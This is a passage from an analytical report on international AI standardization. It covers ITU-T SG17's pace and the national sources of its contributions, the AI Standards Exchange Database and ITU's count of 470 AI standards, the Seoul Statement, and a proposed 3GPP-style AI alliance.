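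The policy paper *Building trust in multimedia authenticity through international standards* makes the case to governments for common standards. The case is fairly strong for provenance and watermarks. A video crosses borders within seconds, and if every country required a different label, platforms and camera makers would have to support them all. Common standards help honest publishers prove that their material is genuine, but they do much less to stop people who want to deceive, because those people can leave the label off.

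### Do the standards come too late?

ITU-T's standards take years to develop, which is slow for AI agents that change within months. When ITU launched the group on agents, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that it was starting "with a focus group rather than a rulebook". The group's first meeting was four months away, and one of the machine-learning group's specifications had taken more than four years to become a Recommendation. SG17's chair, Arnaud Taddei, said at the launch that the group was "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right".

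The need for consensus does not explain all of the delay. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, also relies on agreement among its members, but it issued *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) while X.2211, which has a similar subject, was still in draft.

Some standards last much longer than the products that use them. ITU-T published the first version of X.509 in 1988, and SG17 began work on a tenth edition at its December 2025 meeting (ITU, *Executive Summary*, 2025). Banks, shops and agent suppliers will need a common way to state who an agent represents and what it may do, whichever model it runs on.

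SG17 can also save time by adopting specifications already finished elsewhere. In April 2025 it consented to a text based on OpenID Connect, which lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. In June 2026 it determined a security profile for financial services, FAPI 2.0, also from the OpenID Foundation. SG17 invited the foundation to join the new focus group in July, according to ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026).

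The objection is therefore strongest against texts about particular attacks or products. SG17 plans a report on OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, but the software may have changed beyond recognition by the time the report appears. ITU-T has more time to write identity standards, but Mastercard and Visa already have their own efforts on payments by agents. If the market settles on those, ITU-T may have little left to do but endorse them.

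### Who writes the proposals?

The second complaint dates back to at least 2019, when the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping ITU standards on facial recognition. SG17 now publishes the number of written contributions from each country. Some of the numbers are fractions, probably because several countries submitted some documents together.

| SG17 meeting | All contributions | China | South Korea | UK | US | China and South Korea together |
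|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 189 | 83 | 67 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 79% |
| December 2025 | 221 | 84.5 | 75.5 | 9 | 4 | 72% |
| June 2026 | 221 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 18.5 | 1 | 68% |

These figures cover all of SG17's security work, not only AI. In them, two countries supply most of the proposals, although their share is falling and South Korea has overtaken China. Members from 54 countries attended in June, but African countries together supplied only about eight contributions. They have an equal vote but too few engineers to write drafts.

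SG17's defenders can reply that submitting a proposal doesn't guarantee its approval. Other members can amend a draft, and under the traditional procedure one government can stop it. American companies are also free to take part. Amazon joined SG17 in 2025, and the study group says it has attracted 13 new ITU-T members since the 2024 assembly. Many American engineers prefer to work in other bodies, such as those that write Internet protocols.

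This reply works better against the charge of control than against the charge of influence. A government can veto a bad text but cannot use its veto to get a missing one drafted, so the countries that send proposals largely decide which problems SG17 works on. All of X.1753's listed supporters are Chinese, and all of X.2211's are South Korean. American AI developers, whose models X.2211 would cover, therefore had little part in proposing its requirements and may see little reason to follow them. The lists of supporters do not prove that either text favours its sponsors' companies, and X.2211 builds openly on ISO and IEC's work.

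## The AI Standards Exchange and the count of AI standards

X.2211 is one of several security standards for AI, and ISO, IEC and ETSI have documents on largely the same subjects. A company looking for the AI standards relevant to it must search the websites of half a dozen organizations, each with its own numbering system. ITU's response is a shared catalogue, the AI Standards Exchange Database.

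### From the Global Digital Compact to the launch

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital cooperation, as part of the wider Pact for the Future. ITU traces the database to articles 58 to 60 of the Compact, which it says proposed an exchange for sharing information about AI standards. The IEEE is a worldwide association of engineers that also writes standards. Its Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025) instead credits *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by the UN's advisory body on AI. The Compact could not oblige anyone to take part, and ITU is the only current contributor that belongs to the UN.

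The World Standards Cooperation, the partnership of ITU, ISO and IEC, took up the idea in New Delhi in October 2024 and proposed to have a database running by 2025. ITU launched it on 11 July 2025. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardization bureau, called the nine months of work "a real fast-track operation" in Digital Watch's transcript, *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

The International AI Standards Exchange was the day of talks at the AI for Good summit during which the launch took place, but the IEEE also used the name for the database. The International AI Standards Summit is a separate series of meetings that ITU, ISO and IEC run together, and it was held in New Delhi in October 2024 and in Seoul in December 2025.

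### What a record contains

Five bodies supplied the first entries: ITU, ISO, IEC, the IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes Internet protocols. They divide the work roughly by subject. ISO and IEC write general AI standards in a joint committee, SC 42. The IEEE contributed more than 100 texts, including a series on ethical questions such as transparency and algorithmic bias. ITU's texts mostly concern networks, multimedia and security.

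The database sorts publications into international standards, national standards, technical reports, technical specifications, technical papers, guides and "other publications". It covers drafts as well as texts in force. Standards bodies that want to add their work apply through an online form.

Each record has general details, a description of how the publication relates to the use of AI, and a few other attributes such as whether open-source code exists. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, is a good test of the fields. With the details that ISO (2023) publishes, its record would look roughly like this:

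| Field | Entry for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Title | Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system |
| Standards body and committee | ISO and IEC, JTC 1/SC 42 |
| Type | International standard |
| Date and status | December 2023, published |
| Industry | All |
| Human activity that the AI automates | None in particular |
| Application and use case | Any AI product or service |
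| Link | ISO's sales page |

The general fields are useful because they show at once that the text is finished and who wrote it. The fields on AI use are much less useful here, because 42001 applies to any organization that provides or uses AI, whatever the AI does. They suit narrower standards better. At the launch, for example, Jamoussi demonstrated a search for AI in health, which found three IEEE standards.

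The database links to publications but does not store them. Its link for 42001 would lead to a page where ISO offers a free sample and sells the full 51 pages for 225 Swiss francs. ITU and the IETF let anyone download their standards free, so the cost of reading a listed standard depends on who wrote it. A small firm or a regulator in a poor country can find 42001 in the database but be unable to afford to read its requirements. The database's fields also don't show whether anyone uses a standard, which was the hardest thing to establish about Y.3172, the framework for machine learning in networks.

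### Who runs the database, and what changed in 2026

In its report on the 2025 summit, ITU promised a Coordination Committee of the contributing bodies to oversee the database's content, fields and updates. At the launch, Jamoussi spoke of a steering committee with the same membership. By December 2026, ITU did not appear to have announced any members or meetings. The catalogue's own page, ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*, mentions no such committee and describes ITU as leading the database under the World Standards Cooperation.

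ITU-T has an older coordinating group for AI, but its task is different. According to ITU's *Joint Coordination Activity on Artificial Intelligence (JCA-AI)*, SG13 created the group in July 2022, originally for machine learning, and it began work in March 2023. Under ITU's *Terms of Reference for the Joint Coordination Activity on Artificial Intelligence (JCA-AI)*, it coordinates ITU-T's own work programme, with help from outside bodies.

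The July 2026 summit brought little news of the database. ITU's closing statement, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), covers a new high-level commission and the focus group on AI agents but does not mention the database. The clearest sign of growth came in *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026), where Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardization bureau, listed seven contributors, the original five plus ETSI and South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). The database's page also lists training courses on standards, which Jamoussi had promised for 2026, as a component.

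### What the 470 counts

ITU has published two kinds of total, one for everything in the database and one for its own work.

| Date | Database | ITU's own work | How ITU described its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2025 | Over 700 | – | – |
| 6 November 2025 | Over 700 | Over 400 | AI standards and technical reports, published or under development |
| 17 November 2025 | – | Over 470 | AI standards, published or in development |
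| 30 March 2026 | Over 800 | Over 470 | AI standards and related publications, in development or published |
| June 2026 | Over 870 | – | – |

The figure of 400 comes from a slide by an ITU programme coordinator, Restivo (2025), in *ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T)*. The slide said "over 400", which is consistent with the 470 that ITU gave a UN commission eleven days later. The slide's total included technical reports, but ITU described everything in the commission's total as "AI standards". In March 2026, ITU reported the same number to its Council as "AI standards and related publications".

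The March wording is the most accurate. Technical reports set no requirements, and study groups sometimes reject drafts, as SG17 did with X.2210. Listing drafts in a catalogue is useful because a company that finds one early can still influence it. But a supplier can conform only to an approved text, and ITU has not broken the 470 down by status.

The Council report attributes more than 150 AI-related Recommendations to SG21, the multimedia group. SG13 has approved at least 12, of which 11 deal with machine learning in networks and one, Y.3061, with autonomous networks. Adding SG17's X.1753 gives a rough total of 163, or 35 per cent of the 470.

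The estimate could be too high or too low. SG21's figure may include drafts, and if a third of its 150 were unfinished, the total would fall to about 113. The sum also leaves out five study groups that work on AI, covering network operation, the environment, signalling, service quality and smart cities. If each had approved ten Recommendations, the total would rise to about 213. Approved Recommendations therefore probably make up between a quarter and a little under half of the 470. The rest would be drafts, technical reports, supplements and perhaps reports from ITU's radio sector, which also works on AI.

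SG13 maintains a roadmap of AI standards, but the edition ITU published in November 2022 is too old to give a better answer. It predates SG17's work on AI agents and nearly all the standards on large models. Its table of contents is still a useful guide to what ITU counts. It covers nine ITU-T study groups, a radio group and outside committees such as SC 29, which deals with the coding of pictures, sound and video.

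### When is a standard an AI standard?

Image coding shows how much the total depends on the definition of an AI standard. Ordinary JPEG compresses a photograph with a fixed formula that engineers chose. JPEG AI, which ITU developed with ISO and IEC, uses neural networks trained on many pictures. One network turns the photograph into a compact set of numbers, and another rebuilds the picture from them.

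In one sense this is plainly an AI standard, because it uses machine learning to compress pictures, and two phones can exchange those pictures only if they agree on how to decode them. But its purpose, like that of the old JPEG, is to make files smaller, and it contains nothing to help a ministry make AI safer or fairer. ISO/IEC 42001 is entirely about AI but prescribes no algorithm. A third kind of standard contains no AI but deals with its effects. An example is a format for recording who made a picture, which is one of the subjects of the multimedia authenticity collaboration.

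The database's field for the human activity that AI automates does not settle the matter, because some tasks, such as compressing photographs, were never done by hand. The UK's AI Standards Hub, a national catalogue and training programme, has a simpler field that lets users filter by whether a standard is entirely about AI. Its *Standards Database* covers nearly 300 standards, about a third of the number in ITU's database. Like ITU's database, it includes drafts and takes entries from several standards bodies, so much of the gap probably comes from different criteria for inclusion.

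A broad definition makes sense for an engineer who wants to find every standard that uses machine learning. But it makes the total a poor measure of progress on AI governance, because the total rises whenever a study group replaces a formula with a neural network. Joint texts can inflate it further. JPEG AI has both an ITU number and an ISO/IEC number, so a catalogue that takes entries from ITU and ISO/IEC may list it twice.

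### Does a catalogue reduce duplication?

At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the growing number of standards often confused governments and companies, and that some might overlap or be unfit for purpose. Onoe argued that the database would help, because no organization can cover every technology and each needs to see what the others are doing.

The Exchange helps prevent duplication when people propose a standard without knowing that a similar one exists. ITU-T already requires anyone who proposes a new standard to explain how it relates to existing ones, and a single search makes that check quicker and harder to skip. It would help most with drafts, which are difficult to find from outside the body that is writing them.

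But standards bodies often duplicate each other knowingly. X.2211's editors, for example, knew that ISO and IEC had texts on the same subject. Each body has members who want a standard in their own series, on their own timetable and under rules they can influence. A catalogue gives nobody the power to stop a second draft. Gill proposed that the bodies meet regularly, discuss how standards work in practice and reduce the overlap. That is closer to what the Coordination Committee could do, if its members gave it the authority.

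Hersey (2025), in *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database*, reported that the database's contributors called it only part of a solution. IEC's secretary-general, Philippe Metzger, described it as a "stepping stone" and said that standards bodies would have to be accountable for real outcomes.

The UK Hub offers some evidence of what a catalogue can achieve. Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (2023) found that it had raised awareness of AI standards and that users trusted it as a place to look them up. Nearly 70 per cent of survey respondents agreed that it was already helping the UK's AI community to influence standards. These are real benefits for people who want to find standards or take part in developing them, but the survey result does not show that any standards body dropped or merged a draft. The best evidence that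 ITU's database has this effect would be a study group rejecting a work item because somebody had found an equivalent in the database. ITU does not seem to have reported such a case, and SG17 was still accepting most proposals eleven months after the launch.

Catalogues can also duplicate each other. The UK's AI Standards Hub lists ISO/IEC 42001 too, and in July 2026 the OECD added an entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), to its own collection of AI policies. ITU tried to limit this duplication by making the Hub a partner in the database. According to a notice on the Hub's site in August 2026, it was closed for a transition and would reopen soon. The Alan Turing Institute was stepping back, leaving the National Physical Laboratory and the British Standards Institution in charge. A catalogue goes out of date quickly without staff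 to maintain it, and ITU's also depends on every contributor to keep sending updates.

### The Seoul Statement and a possible rival

The second International AI Standards Summit opened in Seoul on 2 December 2025, with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU, ISO and IEC used it to issue the Seoul Statement. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists its four commitments:

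1. to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, meaning effects on people and society as well as technical performance;
2. to understand better how international standards and human rights affect each other;
3. to strengthen an inclusive community of many kinds of participants that develops and applies AI standards;
4. to work with companies on training and other capacity building.

The first could change what standards contain. For example, an accuracy test for a hiring system might also have to examine which applicants the system wrongly rejects. The second is more cautious because it offers understanding rather than a particular safeguard. None of the four specifies which organization should write which standard or how to handle overlapping drafts. The three organizations have continued to publish together, and in late 2026 ITU announced a joint paper on what the standards system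 offers for frontier AI, the most advanced models.

Eleven months after Seoul, ETSI signed a letter of intent with South Korea's TTA and Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC), according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. The three bodies will study whether a global alliance for AI specifications, modelled on 3GPP, would be worthwhile. ETSI described the model as industry-led.

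All three signatories are partners in 3GPP, so they know how it works. Regional standards bodies pool their work there, engineers from companies write one set of specifications, and each regional body then publishes the result as its own standard. This reduces duplication during drafting, which a catalogue cannot do. It also puts the companies that will build the products in charge of the text, which gives them a reason to use it. But governments, and countries without large technology companies, have less say in 3GPP than at ITU.

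The telecom approach may also transfer badly to AI. Phones have to connect with each other, which forces rival makers to agree on standards. AI agents that deal with each other's systems create a similar need. But a hospital's diagnostic model or a bank's credit model doesn't have to connect with rival models, so its supplier loses little by ignoring a common standard.

The signatories have so far agreed only to preliminary work, and no alliance exists. If one forms, ITU could still have a part in it. In mobile networks, ITU's radio sector sets the requirements for each generation, 3GPP writes detailed specifications to meet them, and ITU then recognizes the result. Under a similar division for AI, ITU would set the general requirements, and most of the technical drafting would happen elsewhere. ETSI and TTA both supply entries to the AI Standards Exchange Database, but they still looked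 for another place to write the standards.

ITU has also looked for closer ties with industry. In November 2026 it signed a letter of intent with the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, to cooperate on open AI for telecoms. De Looper (2026) reported in *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* that the letter is not binding and has no funding or timetable yet.
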